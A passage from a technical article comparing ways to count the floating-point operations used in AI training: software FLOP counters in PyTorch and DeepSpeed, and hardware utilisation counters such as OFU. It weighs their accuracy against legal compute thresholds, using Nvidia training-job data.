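Many developers write custom GPU kernels in a language called Triton, and the development version of PyTorch's *FlopCounterMode* has a setting for them. By default, the counter handles a Triton kernel without running it, which leaves the kernel's output untouched. Later operations would then use meaningless numbers, so the default is unsuitable for real training. Turning the setting on makes the kernel run. The same setting covers higher-order operators, which take a function as input. If one has no formula, the counter runs it with a warning, lists it as unsupported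 and counts nothing inside it. Ordinary operations without a formula run and count as zero under either setting.

A developer can solve the problem by registering a formula for a custom kernel, which works in the same way as a Pallas cost estimate. PyTorch's own example of such a formula returns zero, with a comment that this suits operations that take negligible compute, but the developer decides which operations those are.

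Running the counter also takes time. The post that introduced an early version, *The "Ideal" PyTorch FLOP Counter (with __torch_dispatch__)*, reports an overhead of 30–40 microseconds per operation, compared with less than one for PyTorch's profiler. For a training step with 10,000 operations, that adds 0.3–0.4 seconds. Developers therefore have good reason to run the counter for a single step and multiply the result by the number of steps, which they get from their logs.

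### DeepSpeed's profiler

The profiler in DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for training large models, works at a higher level than PyTorch's counter. According to DeepSpeed's source code, the profiler replaces a fixed list of PyTorch functions with its own versions. Each replacement calculates the number of operations from the function's inputs, adds it to the total and then calls the original function.

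| Operation | DeepSpeed's cost (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Linear layer | 2 × input elements × width of the output |
| Built-in attention | 4S²d for one sequence of S tokens |
| ReLU, GELU or softmax | 1 per element |
| Layer normalisation | 5 per element, or 4 without learned weights |
| Embedding lookup or dropout | 0 |

For the worked example, these formulas give almost exactly the hand-calculated total. Two layer normalisations and one GELU activation add about 2.3 × 10^8 FLOP per layer, or 0.012%. The attention formula doesn't account for the option to skip later tokens, so it would count 8.80 × 10^12 FLOP even if the kernel did only half of that. Missing kernels have the opposite effect and make the count too low.

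Anything outside the list adds nothing to the total, so an attention kernel from a separate library would again leave it 14% too low. DeepSpeed replaces the function behind Python's @ symbol, which multiplies matrices, but not the one behind *, which multiplies element by element. Two programs that do identical arithmetic can therefore get slightly different counts, depending on how the multiplication is written in the code.

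DeepSpeed estimates the backward pass instead of intercepting it. It assumes that the backward pass takes twice the forward total, plus a user-supplied factor for recomputation that defaults to zero. If the software repeats the whole forward pass and the user leaves the factor at zero, the profiler gives 1.85 × 10^14 FLOP for the example's training step instead of 2.46 × 10^14. When a model is spread over several GPUs, DeepSpeed also multiplies the forward count from one GPU by the number of GPUs sharing the model, which assumes that they all do the same amount of work.

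The documentation for the function that returns the profiler's total describes the result as a number of multiply-accumulate operations, but the code counts each multiply-accumulate as two FLOP. A developer who relied on the documentation and doubled the result would report twice the real compute. The profiler's printed output also states that the count is a theoretical estimate, so a rate based on it can exceed the system's maximum throughput.

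### Operations with no agreed cost

Exponentials, divisions and similar functions have no natural operation count, unlike matrix multiplications. In *On Counting FLOPs/Energy for the Model*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user describes a model built almost entirely from indexing and element-wise operations. Several standard profilers gave different results for it, so the user planned to count a division as 4 FLOP and an exponential as 8. Flopscope counts an exponential as 16 FLOP, while DeepSpeed counts a softmax, which needs both an exponential and a division, as 1 FLOP per element.

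A reply in the thread suggests looking at what the chip does. On Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, a division typically becomes one special-function instruction, six floating-point instructions and a branch, and unusual inputs take a slower path. No fixed operation count for division can therefore be right for every chip and every input. But in the worked example, these operations are such a small share of the total that even a tenfold change in DeepSpeed's operation counts for normalisation and activations would move it by only about 0.1%. The disagreement hardly matters for today's large transformers, though it does matter for unusual architectures like the forum user's.

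### Reading the program instead of a description

The best argument for these tools is that they work from the code that trains the model. With a formula, the developer has to know that some layers use full attention while others don't, or that the reinforcement-learning software makes an extra forward pass. A tool counts these operations without anyone adding a term for them, provided the program contains them and the tool supports them. The tools can also settle questions that a formula leaves open. For example, when a model computes attention with ordinary matrix multiplications, the compiled graph shows whether the model calculates scores for later tokens and then discards them.

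Software that takes the dimensions from the tensors would also avoid some human mistakes, such as the error in Epoch AI's convolutional example. PyTorch's counter breaks its total down by module and operation, so a developer could report a reference model separately from the model in training. Anyone who has the code and the same software versions can repeat a static count without the training data or the finished weights.

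The drawback is that developers built these tools to make programs faster. DeepSpeed's *Flops Profiler* describes its tool as a way to find and eliminate inefficiencies. The post that introduced PyTorch's counter describes it as a showcase for a new feature and a profiler that is easy to modify. XLA has another cost model only for scheduling. OpenXLA's *LHS Cost Model* describes it as a mix of performance tables and analytical models that helps the compiler minimise running time.

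For these purposes, a rough count is often enough. XLA uses its GPU cost model mainly to decide whether fusing two operations would make them faster, so the model only has to rank the alternatives correctly. thomasjoerg compares the model's predicted times with measured ones and finds a mostly linear relationship, with most outliers within a factor of ten. The comparison measures running time, so it doesn't show how accurate the operation counts are. It does show how much error XLA's developers can accept, which is far more than an AI developer can accept when reporting compute against a legal threshold.

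JAX's developers say they offer the cost analysis for manual inspection and debugging, not as a reliable interface for other programs. The analysis can return nothing if the compiler doesn't provide one, and its values can change between versions, types of chip and even repeated calls. An auditor would need at least the exact software versions, a list of custom kernels and the formulas used for them.

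Missing kernels are harder to catch than miscounted loops. Counting a 32-layer loop only once gives a total so low that a quick comparison with 6ND would reveal the error. But if the counter misses the attention kernel in the worked example, it reports 5.28 × 10^13 FLOP. The forward-pass version of 6ND, 2 FLOP per weight per token, also leaves out attention and gives exactly the same total, so a developer who used it as a check would wrongly conclude that the counter was correct.

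## The case for measuring operations on the chip

An attention kernel that a framework counter misses still runs on the chip's tensor units, so a hardware counter registers it without anyone supplying a formula. Erben and colleagues and Pedersen and colleagues both argue for relying on the hardware. Erben and colleagues recommend hardware-based estimates as the main method because they want a total that regulators can use. They wrote as outside experts, so this isn't the European Commission's position. Pedersen and colleagues want to know how well a company uses its chips.

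People call three different approaches hardware-based. Erben and colleagues multiply chip-hours by a utilisation figure, Pedersen and colleagues read counters on the chips, and an Nvidia tool counts the instructions in each kernel.

### Why measure at all

Erben and colleagues call hardware-based totals technique-agnostic, because the chips have to do the arithmetic whatever the training method. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which ran its network many times to evaluate positions. A formula would need an extra term for this search, as it would for the text that a language model generates during reinforcement learning. Counters would register the operations used to generate that text without anyone counting tokens.

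A hardware-based total also doesn't depend on trade secrets such as the architecture. A cloud company could help check a rough estimate against its records of what customers ran. Erben and colleagues add that the method is simple. A detailed formula requires understanding every phase of training, whereas a hardware-based estimate multiplies the same few numbers for any model.

Pedersen and colleagues' main argument is that hardware counters can cover more workloads. When they reviewed a group of Nvidia's internal clusters, only about 20% of workloads reported MFU. To report it, a training program has to calculate its own FLOP and send the result to a logging tool, so covering the rest would have meant changing code across hundreds of users and configurations. Developers also have to update the FLOP formulas, but not the counters, for each new architecture, and Pedersen and colleagues found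 cases where the formulas were wrong.

In one example, a robotics lab trained a model on 256 H100s. Nobody had calculated the model's FLOP per token, but the hardware counters showed that the tensor units were less busy than expected. This was because someone had left on a debugging setting that made the chips wait for extra checks. Turning it off raised utilisation by a factor of 2.5. Applying the later utilisation to the earlier chip-hours would have overstated the compute by the same factor.

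Measurement also helps when only the chip maker can read the code. For *HPC AI500*, a benchmark for AI supercomputers, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2020) wanted to count the FLOP used to train two image models. Training called many kernels from Nvidia's libraries, whose source code isn't public, so the researchers couldn't work out the operations kernel by kernel and used hardware counters instead.

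### Chip-hours times utilisation

Erben and colleagues calculate training compute as

C = N × H × L × U

where N is the number of chips (not parameters, as in 6ND), H is the peak FLOP/s of one chip at the precision used, L is the length of the run in seconds and U is the utilisation. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. If a cluster of that size ran for 70 days at 40% utilisation, the total would be 16,384 × (9.89 × 10^14) × (6.05 × 10^6) × 0.4 = 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

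A developer already knows N and L, since it keeps track of such an expensive resource, but U is harder to determine. Erben and colleagues give 20–60% as the usual range for language models, so the total for this cluster could be from 2.0 × 10^25 to 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP. In Nvidia's review, the workloads that reported MFU averaged about 20%, so assuming 40% for them would have doubled their estimated total.

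The source of U also determines whether C is a measurement. Erben and colleagues define U as MFU, so multiplying it by chips, peak rate and time normally returns the calculated total, as in *Planner-R1*. If the MFU formula omits AlphaGo Zero's search or a reinforcement-learning model's text generation, C omits it too. The method is technique-agnostic only if U comes from counters, so the argument for regulating by chip-hours depends on the kind of measurement Pedersen and colleagues propose.

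Published peak rates can also mislead. *Pagoda* (Prashanthi, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) studied an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer for running AI outside data centres. Nvidia's eight-bit rate assumes sparse matrices, in which half the weights are zero and the chip skips them. The researchers halved this rate for ordinary matrices, then divided by four for 32-bit arithmetic. They warn that the result may still be unrealistically high. Using a sparse rate for H when estimating an ordinary training run, with a guessed U, would double C.

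Erben and colleagues prefer hardware-based estimates, but in an annex they suggest that developers also calculate 6ND and report the harmonic mean of the two. The harmonic mean of two different numbers is lower than their ordinary average, which could matter near a threshold. For estimates of 0.8 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold of 10^25, while the harmonic mean is 0.99 × 10^25, just below it.

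### Activity counters that run throughout training

Nvidia's monitoring software, Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), reads hardware counters while a chip runs. Nvidia's documentation for these readings, *Profiling*, defines tensor activity as the fraction of cycles in which the tensor units were active, averaged over an interval that is one second by default and can be as short as a tenth of a second. The overhead is low and the training program needs no changes, so the counters can run throughout training. Pedersen and colleagues analysed 711 hours of such readings from a training run on 6,144 chips.

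A complete record still takes care. On certain chips, DCGM can't read every counter at once, so it switches between groups and estimates each value from samples. Some of Nvidia's developer tools need the same counters, and an engineer has to pause DCGM to use them. DCGM records blanks during the pause, and a total that treats those blanks as zeros leaves out any work the chips did in that time. Reading the counters also requires administrator rights, which a customer renting chips may not have.

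*Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer interface that Nvidia supports on the H100 and later chips. A program takes one reading before the work and another after it, and the interface averages the activity between them, so it doesn't miss short bursts. The researchers, at RWTH Aachen University, used it for four weeks on a cluster with 208 H100s and saw no conflict with Nvidia's other tools. But it gives users only percentages, not raw counts, so anyone who wants the number of busy cycles has to calculate it from the percentage, the clock speed and the time.

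The amount of data is another practical problem. Reading 16,384 chips every 30 seconds for 70 days would produce 3.3 billion readings of each counter. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, Erben and colleagues expect a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, so many of the individual logs would have gaps. They suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster instead.

### Instruction counts for individual kernels

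Nsight Compute, Nvidia's tool for programmers who want to speed up their kernels, comes closer to counting operations. It can report how many additions, multiplications, fused multiply-adds and tensor instructions each kernel executed. Prashanthi and colleagues converted these to FLOP as follows:

FLOP = additions + multiplications + 2 × fused multiply-adds + 2,048 × tensor instructions

The 2,048 figure is for Nvidia's Ampere generation of chips, and it doesn't always hold even there. Pedersen and colleagues describe Ampere's 16-bit tensor instruction as multiplying tiles of 16 × 8 × 16, which takes 4,096 FLOP. Prashanthi and colleagues' models mostly used TF32, a format that runs at half the 16-bit rate, which probably explains the lower figure. The factor for converting instruction counts to FLOP therefore depends on precision as well as chip generation. But Nsight Compute has separate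 tensor counters for different precisions, so a developer can tell which factor to use.

The drawback is overhead, which Nvidia's *Profiling Guide* says depends heavily on the number and type of metrics collected. The tool often can't collect them all in one pass, and someone replying on Nvidia's developer forum expected even two closely related tensor-unit counters to need different passes. Jiang and colleagues found that training ran hundreds of times slower with NVProf, an older Nvidia tool. At a hundredfold slowdown, a 70-day run would take 19 years.

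Researchers therefore count the operations in a small sample of the training run and multiply. Jiang and colleagues counted the operations for 500 images of extreme weather and got 691 billion FLOP per image. Their benchmark goes through 13,140 images 50 times, so the full run would take about 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP. This total combines a count measured on the chip with a number of images taken from the training plan. It would be wrong if later steps differed from the sample, for example because the developer moved to longer sequences.

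Prashanthi and colleagues moved further from measuring the actual run by counting 20 batches on a desktop GPU, because the Jetson doesn't support all the counters they needed. They reasoned that a model's FLOP count doesn't depend on the hardware. This is true of the operations the model requires, but the operations a chip executes also include padding, which varies with the chip and its software.

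| Method | What it reads | Overhead | Runs throughout training? | Also needed for a FLOP total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours × peak × utilisation | Number of chips, running time | Almost none | Yes | Peak rate, utilisation |
| Activity counters (DCGM) | Share of cycles in which tensor units were busy | Low | Yes | Clock speed, precision, time |
| Instruction counts (Nsight Compute) | Instructions of each type in each kernel | High | No, only a sample | FLOP per instruction, number of steps |

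Only the activity counters can both run throughout training and measure how busy the chips are. But their readings are the least direct measure of operations, and converting them into an operation count takes several steps.

### From busy cycles to utilisation

Tensor activity can overstate utilisation, because a chip doesn't always run at full speed. Nvidia's documentation includes a test in which an A100's tensor units were active in about 93% of cycles. The chip's peak is 312 trillion FLOP/s, and 93% of that is 290 trillion, but the test program reached only about 253 trillion. A clock running at 87% of its maximum speed would account for the gap, but Nvidia doesn't explain it or give the clock speed.

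Pedersen and colleagues correct for the clock in their measure, OFU. They start by treating the share of busy cycles as an estimate of how much work the chip does per cycle:

tensor activity = busy cycles ÷ all cycles ≈ actual FLOP per cycle ÷ peak FLOP per cycle

Peak FLOP/s assumes the maximum clock speed. At a lower speed the chip can do as much in each cycle, but it gets through fewer cycles per second. Multiplying by the ratio of the clock speeds turns the estimate into one per second:

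OFU = tensor activity × (actual clock ÷ maximum clock) ≈ actual FLOP/s ÷ peak FLOP/s

For example, if an H100's tensor units are busy in 60% of cycles and its clock averages 1,372 MHz, or 75% of the 1,830 MHz maximum, its OFU is 0.60 × 0.75 = 45%.

The correction can be large. In one of Pedersen and colleagues' tests, an H100 multiplied large BF16 matrices continuously while its power and temperature controls varied the clock speed between about 1,201 and 1,558 MHz. The average was 1,352 MHz, or 74% of the chip's maximum. The chip's average OFU couldn't have exceeded 74%, even with its tensor units busy in every cycle.

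Pedersen and colleagues' clock readings are less reliable than their activity readings, because DCGM averages tensor activity over the interval but reads clock speed at a single moment. Suppose a chip works at 1,900 MHz for half an interval and idles at 345 MHz for the other half. About 85% of its cycles fall in the busy half. Multiplying 85% by the average clock speed of about 1,120 MHz gives the correct number of busy cycles per second. Multiplying it by a reading of 1,900 MHz, taken during the busy half, gives 69% too many.

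Over a long run these errors mostly cancel out. In a 50-minute test on Nvidia's GB200, Pedersen and colleagues found that reading the clock every 30 seconds instead of every second left an uncertainty of less than 0.22 percentage points in OFU. They advise against longer intervals because DCGM averages tensor activity over at most 30 seconds.

### Which maximum clock?

The maximum clock speed in this formula has to be that of the tensor units. An H100's processor blocks can run at up to 1,980 MHz, but its tensor units reach only 1,830 MHz in BF16 and most other formats for AI training. The published peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s is based on the lower speed (132 blocks × 4,096 FLOP per cycle × 1,830 MHz). Using 1,980 MHz instead would give 1,071 trillion FLOP/s, about 8% more than Nvidia's published figure. Pedersen and colleagues found no public figure for a separate tensor clock on the GB200,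 so they used the general maximum of 2,062 MHz, which reproduces the published peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s.

For a total, consistency matters more than the choice of maximum. Multiplying OFU by the peak rate cancels the maximum clock out:

FLOP = tensor activity × actual clock × blocks × FLOP per cycle per block × time

A developer who divides by 1,980 MHz to get OFU and then multiplies by the published peak of 989 trillion operations per second will report a total that is 7.6% too low.

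### Busy cycles and precision

The formula above still includes FLOP per cycle, which depends on precision. An H100 block does 4,096 FLOP per cycle in BF16 and 8,192 in FP8, but the counter for tensor activity registers one busy cycle either way. At 45% OFU for an hour, an H100 has done

- 0.45 × 989 trillion × 3,600 = 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP if it used BF16
- 0.45 × 1,978 trillion × 3,600 = 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP if it used FP8.

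Pedersen and colleagues describe OFU as precision-agnostic and consider this a strength. It is useful for their purpose, because an OFU of 45% means the chip was equally busy in either format. But for a regulator who counts operations equally at every precision, OFU leaves the total uncertain by a factor of two.

The training run on 6,144 GB200s normally mixed BF16, FP8 and NVFP4, a four-bit format, but engineers sometimes switched to BF16 alone while looking for faults. When they did, the program's calculated FLOP/s stayed roughly constant, while OFU rose because BF16 needs more busy cycles for the same number of operations. Multiplying OFU by one fixed peak rate would have shown an increase in compute that didn't happen.

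For mixed precision, Pedersen and colleagues combine the peak rates into an effective peak:

effective peak = total FLOP ÷ (BF16 FLOP ÷ BF16 peak + FP8 FLOP ÷ FP8 peak + …)

If an H100 does half its operations in BF16 and half in FP8, the effective peak is 1,319 trillion FLOP/s, and an hour at 45% OFU comes to 2.1 × 10^18 FLOP. If each format instead takes up half of the busy cycles, the total is 2.4 × 10^18. A developer therefore has to know how the operations divide between formats, which tensor activity alone doesn't show. If the developer took the split from the model's design, the total would again be partly calculated.

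Erben and colleagues suggest assuming the smallest number format a run used when the chip's readings don't distinguish between formats. This can't understate the total, but it can overstate it. A GB200's peak in NVFP4 is four times its peak in BF16, so a run that used mostly BF16 and a little NVFP4 could have a total nearly four times too high. A developer just under a legal threshold would then have a reason to avoid small formats even where they work well.

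More specific counters could settle part of the question. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* lists separate tensor-activity readings for eight-bit integer, 16-bit floating-point, 64-bit, FP8 and TF32 instructions, but marks them as available only on some systems. The interface that Wassermann and colleagues describe splits tensor activity into integer, half precision and double precision, and has no category for FP8.

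Even with separate counters, the chip may not use the number format specified in the code. Pedersen and colleagues found that Nvidia's matrix library can send TF32 multiplications to kernels that make heavy use of the 16-bit units. A developer who honestly reported TF32 would apply the wrong peak rate to some of the busy cycles. A counter for each format would record what the chip executed.

### Arithmetic outside the tensor units

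OFU leaves out the small share of operations that the ordinary arithmetic units do. Most formulas leave them out too, so this hardly affects comparisons between OFU and the formulas.

Erben and colleagues write that hardware-based estimates include these operations by default, but OFU doesn't, and neither does multiplying chip-hours by a normal MFU. A developer could add DCGM's readings for the ordinary units, but its 32-bit counter combines floating-point and integer instructions, and integer work such as calculating memory addresses isn't FLOP. For an unusual model that does much of its arithmetic outside the tensor units, none of these methods would give a reliable total. Sampling some steps with Nsight Compute would work better, since it counts floating-point instructions by type.

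### What the work was for

An activity counter doesn't identify the program or kernel that kept the chip busy. Nvidia describes these readings as "interval averages, not a kernel trace". In the robotics lab, the counters showed low utilisation, but the engineers needed a trace from PyTorch's profiler to find the debugging setting.

This matters less for whole jobs, because the cluster's records show when each job ran and on which chips. Pedersen and colleagues matched their readings to jobs this way. Within a job, the counters don't separate useful training from recomputation, padding and steps that the developer later discards. If a rule excludes some of these, the developer has to estimate and subtract them.

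Jobs that share a chip are harder to separate. Erben and colleagues point out that utilisation readings don't distinguish, for example, training in FP16 from text generation in FP8 on the same chip. Nvidia lets operators split some GPUs into as many as seven partitions, and DCGM can report on each one. Those reports would separate two jobs in different partitions, but not two processes in the same one.

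Erben and colleagues respond by advising regulators not to exclude specific techniques from the definition of training compute. But their guidance excludes failed experiments and the generation of reusable synthetic data, both of which may run on the cluster that trains the final model. A developer following that guidance would need job records, and possibly separate chips, to calculate the reportable total from counter readings.

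Counters also cover only hardware that the developer controls. If a developer trains its model on answers bought from another company's model through an online service, those answers were produced on someone else's chips. Where a rule counts that compute, the developer would have to ask the other company for readings or use a formula instead, and the formula would need the model's size, which the other company may keep secret.

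## How closely calculated and measured totals agree

Nobody knows the true operation count of a large training run, so when a calculated total differs from a measured one, the wrong figure can't be identified from the difference alone. For a single matrix multiplication, the required number of operations can be calculated exactly from the matrix dimensions. Pedersen and colleagues therefore tested OFU, their utilisation measure based on tensor activity and clock speed, on matrix multiplications before comparing it with MFU on real training jobs. OFU was usually within a few percentage points of the true utilisation on the multiplications, but it differed from MFU by a factor of two in some training jobs.

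### Tile padding

Padding arises because a chip computes a large matrix product in fixed-size tiles and fills any gaps with zeros. Suppose a chip multiplies an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix, and its tiles measure t_m, t_k and t_n along the three dimensions. The first dimension grows to

padded m = ⌈m ÷ t_m⌉ × t_m

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number, and k and n grow in the same way. The product requires 2mkn FLOP, but the chip executes 2 × padded m × padded k × padded n.

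For example, when a chip multiplies two 300 × 300 matrices using tile sizes t_m = t_n = 128 and t_k = 64, the dimensions round up to 384, 384 and 320. The chip therefore executes 94.4 million FLOP, 75% more than the 54 million the product requires. For two 4,100 × 4,100 matrices, the same tile sizes add only 7.7%, because padding is a much smaller share of the work.

Many newer kernels also group tiles into clusters and round the tile count up to fill the last cluster. A matrix of 1,280 rows fits exactly into five tiles of 256 rows each, but if the kernel processes tiles in pairs, the chip computes six, which is 20% more work.

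Pedersen and colleagues measured the overhead on H100 and GB200 chips by running one matrix multiplication at a time under Nsight Compute and comparing its count with 2mkn. They used square matrices from 128 to 16,384 in steps of 128, plus about 1,000 of random size. For matrices of at least 4,096 whose size was a multiple of 128, the overhead averaged 2–3% and peaked at about 9%. For random sizes above 4,096, it averaged about 5% and peaked at about 12%. For sizes below 512, it could exceed 50%, but large models rarely use matrices that small. Llama 3.1 405B's feed-forward matrices measure 16,384 × 53,248. Both dimensions are multiples of 128, and either would still be one if it were split across eight chips.

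The overhead also depends on which kernel Nvidia's matrix library selects. On the GB200, the library used one family of kernels for FP16, FP8 and NVFP4, and their overhead settled at 2–4% for large matrices. It used other families for TF32, and their overhead reached 33% for small matrices and fell more slowly as the matrices grew.

For the main family, the kernel's name contains its tile and cluster sizes. With these sizes, the rounding formula predicted Nsight Compute's count to within 1,000 FLOP in every case the researchers tested. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP, so an error of 1,000 FLOP would be less than one part in 100 million. A calculation that includes padding can therefore match the measured count almost perfectly, but a developer would need to know the shape and kernel of every multiplication in the run.

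### OFU on known multiplications

Nsight Compute counts instructions, while OFU infers utilisation from busy cycles, so OFU needed a separate test. Pedersen and colleagues ran 500 matrix multiplications of random dimensions for each of seven combinations of chip and number format. They repeated each multiplication for five minutes while a profiler read the counters 10,000 times a second. They calculated the true utilisation from 2mkn, the running time and the chip's peak rate, and compared it with OFU. To correct for padding, they then multiplied OFU by 2mkn and divided it by the FLOP that Nsight Compute had counted.

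| Chip | Format | Mean error of OFU (percentage points) | Mean error after correction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | FP16 | 1.90 | 0.06 |
| H100 | TF32 | 3.46 | 0.50 |
| H100 | FP8 | 1.58 | 0.07 |
| GB200 | FP16 | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| GB200 | TF32 | 2.10 | 1.03 |
| GB200 | FP8 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| GB200 | NVFP4 | 1.21 | 1.15 |

On the H100, the correction removes nearly all of the error, so padding explains almost the whole gap. On the GB200, it barely helps except for TF32, and it makes FP8 slightly worse. The correction moved OFU on this chip from about one point too high to about one point too low. The researchers suspect that reading the counters so often caused the remaining error. The uncorrected GB200 figures therefore look accurate partly because two errors offset each other.

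An error of one percentage point in utilisation changes the FLOP total more when utilisation is low. The total changes by 1.8% if a chip runs at 55% of its peak, and by 4% at 25%, which is closer to what Nvidia's training jobs achieved. Operators of a real training run would also have to use uncorrected OFU, because the correction needs a separate Nsight Compute count for each multiplication.

A different test on the GB200 gave larger discrepancies. Pedersen and colleagues measured how much faster the chip multiplied large matrices in each format than in TF32, and found speedups of 1.78 for BF16, 3.27 for FP8 and 6.10 for NVFP4. Multiplying OFU by each format's peak rate gave estimates of 1.85, 3.51 and 6.75, which are 4%, 7% and 11% too high. The researchers consider this close agreement, and it is close enough for monitoring efficiency. But a developer who used OFU to compare the operations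 in an NVFP4 run with those in a TF32 run would overstate the ratio by about a tenth.

These tests are the strongest evidence that tensor activity can substitute for an operation count, because the correct count doesn't depend on assumptions about a training run. But they cover only continuous matrix multiplication on one chip. In real training, chips also wait for data and for each other, the matrices vary in size, and counting the operations requires a formula for the whole model.

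### 608 training jobs

Pedersen and colleagues compared MFU and OFU on 608 real training jobs that an internal Nvidia research group ran on H100s over two weeks in 2025. The jobs came from 26 users, had 80 configurations and used between 8 and 5,888 GPUs each. Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training software, calculated the FLOP for each job's MFU. The researchers computed OFU from counter readings taken every 30 seconds during the same period and averaged over all of the job's GPUs.

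MFU and OFU need to cover the same period to be comparable, because MFU can be higher in steady running than over a whole job, as in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. An OFU for the whole job and an MFU for steady running would differ even if both were correct.

Across the 608 jobs, MFU and OFU differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points per job, about a quarter of the typical utilisation. Their nearly identical averages, 25.1% for MFU and 25.0% for OFU, are therefore a misleading guide to how closely they agree on a single job. The two figures were within ten points of each other in 79.4% of jobs and more than 20 points apart in 6.7%. Their correlation was 0.53, where 1 means that the points lie on a straight line and 0 means no linear relationship.

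The average gap varied widely with job size. This table lists every group of at least 30 jobs, plus the nine largest jobs.

| GPUs per job | Jobs | Mean MFU (%) | Mean gap between MFU and OFU (percentage points) | Gap as a share of MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 48 | 23.8 | 12.2 | 51% |
| 64 | 52 | 23.6 | 2.2 | 9% |
| 128 | 48 | 24.3 | 4.5 | 19% |
| 256 | 76 | 20.1 | 9.1 | 45% |
| 288 | 65 | 40.1 | 18.0 | 45% |
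| 512 | 144 | 23.9 | 3.6 | 15% |
| 768 | 57 | 16.9 | 1.2 | 7% |
| 1,024 | 49 | 35.0 | 4.1 | 12% |
| 2,944 | 33 | 24.0 | 2.6 | 11% |
| 5,888 | 9 | 13.6 | 1.5 | 11% |

Pedersen and colleagues stress that every group with at least 768 GPUs had an average gap of less than five percentage points. That is encouraging for regulation, since the runs that approach legal thresholds use thousands of chips. But utilisation in some of these jobs was low, so a small gap could still be 11% or 12% of the total.

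Megatron-LM overstated the FLOP in the 65 jobs that ran on 288 GPUs, which would have raised the average MFU by up to two points. Because the overall averages of MFU and OFU still matched, OFU must have been higher than MFU in the other jobs, by up to two points on average.

The researchers examined the jobs with the largest disagreements and found two errors in Megatron-LM's FLOP formulas, which affected 82 jobs. Excluding those jobs raised the correlation to 0.78, the figure in the paper's abstract. It is fair to exclude jobs with a known programming error, but because the researchers started with the largest disagreements, they would have missed any job in which a wrong formula happened to agree with OFU. Among the remaining 526 jobs, MFU and OFU still differed by more than ten points in about 88 (16.7%).

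The two errors can't explain all the large gaps. The 16-GPU and 256-GPU groups together contain 124 jobs, more than the 82 with a known error, and account for about a third of the total disagreement. Pedersen and colleagues don't explain either group. The gap in the 16-GPU group was almost constant, with a standard deviation of only two points around an average of 12.2, so it probably reflects a shared cause, such as work that the formula left out, rather than random noise in the readings.

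### Three disagreements the researchers traced

One of the 288-GPU jobs trained a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters. Its reported MFU of 54.27% made it look like one of the most efficient jobs on Nvidia's clusters, but its OFU was 25.58%. The model compressed each token's representation from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts. Megatron-LM calculated the FLOP as if the experts processed all 2,048 numbers, which overstated the experts' arithmetic fourfold and the whole model's about threefold.

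Correcting the formula reduced MFU to 18.45%. The calculated total had been 2.1 times the measured one, and now the measured total was 1.4 times the calculated one. For one day on 288 H100s using BF16, the three utilisation figures correspond to

- 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP with the original formula
- 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP from OFU
- 4.5 × 10^21 FLOP with the corrected formula.

Pedersen and colleagues report the remaining gap as a relative error of 27.9% but don't explain it. Recomputing the whole forward pass would have added a third to the chips' work, and padding of about 4% would cover the rest. But they don't say whether this job used recomputation, and the corrected formula may still have left something out. The case therefore proves that the first formula was badly wrong, but not that OFU was right.

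The other error in Megatron-LM affected hybrid models, which combine several types of layer. One such model, with eight billion parameters, had attention, ordinary feed-forward, mixture-of-experts and Mamba layers. Mamba layers carry a running summary of the sequence instead of comparing each token with earlier ones. The software counted every layer as attention plus an ordinary feed-forward block. As a result, MFU was 24.51%, compared with an OFU of 15.56%.

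With the formula corrected to count each type of layer separately, later runs of a similar model on 1,536 GPUs had an MFU of 17.8–18.0% and an OFU of 18.5–18.7%. This is better evidence for OFU than the 288-GPU case, because the corrected formula and the counters agreed to within 3–4% on new runs. But the researchers don't give a corrected figure for the original job, so it is unclear whether the formula was that job's only problem.

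The last case was a separate run on 256 GB200s that trained an eight-billion-parameter model to generate images and videos. MFU was 26% and OFU was 34%. The software repeated the forward pass to save memory, and the formula left out the repeat. Including it raised the calculated figure to 33%, within about one point of OFU.

MFU is meant to leave out recomputation, though Pedersen and colleagues describe this omission as a flaw in the formula. The 26% figure is a correct MFU and the 33% figure is an HFU under the definitions of Korthikanti and colleagues, so the formula and the counters were both accurate but covered different work. A developer following the Frontier Model Forum's rules would report the total based on 26%, and a total based on OFU would be about 30% too high.

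The researchers conclude from their case studies that large disagreements consistently came from wrong formulas rather than from OFU. The hybrid models support this conclusion, but the 288-GPU job supports it only partly, and nobody has explained the 16-GPU and 256-GPU groups. The cases do show that a low-overhead hardware reading can reveal a threefold error that developers had not noticed in a formula they were using.

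### A month on 6,144 GPUs

Pedersen and colleagues also tested OFU on the month-long run that trained a hybrid mixture-of-experts model on 6,144 GB200s in 174 jobs. The correlation between MFU and OFU was 0.718 when they were compared moment by moment. It rose to 0.977 when each was averaged over a whole job, because short-term noise in the clock readings and the workload mostly cancelled out. A total for a whole run should benefit from the same averaging.

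The correlation of 0.977 is limited evidence that the totals agree, since all 174 jobs trained the same kind of model with the same software. If the FLOP formula had given totals 30% too low for every job, every MFU would also have been 30% too low and the correlation wouldn't have changed. The correlation does show that OFU can be used to distinguish efficient jobs from inefficient ones, which is what Nvidia wanted it for.

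MFU and OFU differed by less than one percentage point on average, both when the run mixed number formats and when engineers switched to BF16 alone. A constant 30% error would have shown up in this comparison unless another error offset it. The paper plots utilisation relative to its average without giving the average, so the gap can't be converted into a share of the total. One point would be 5% of the total at 20% utilisation and 2.5% at 40%.

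The utilisation rates agree in the comparison, but nobody calculated the month's total from the counters alone and compared it with the formula's total.

### Checks by other researchers

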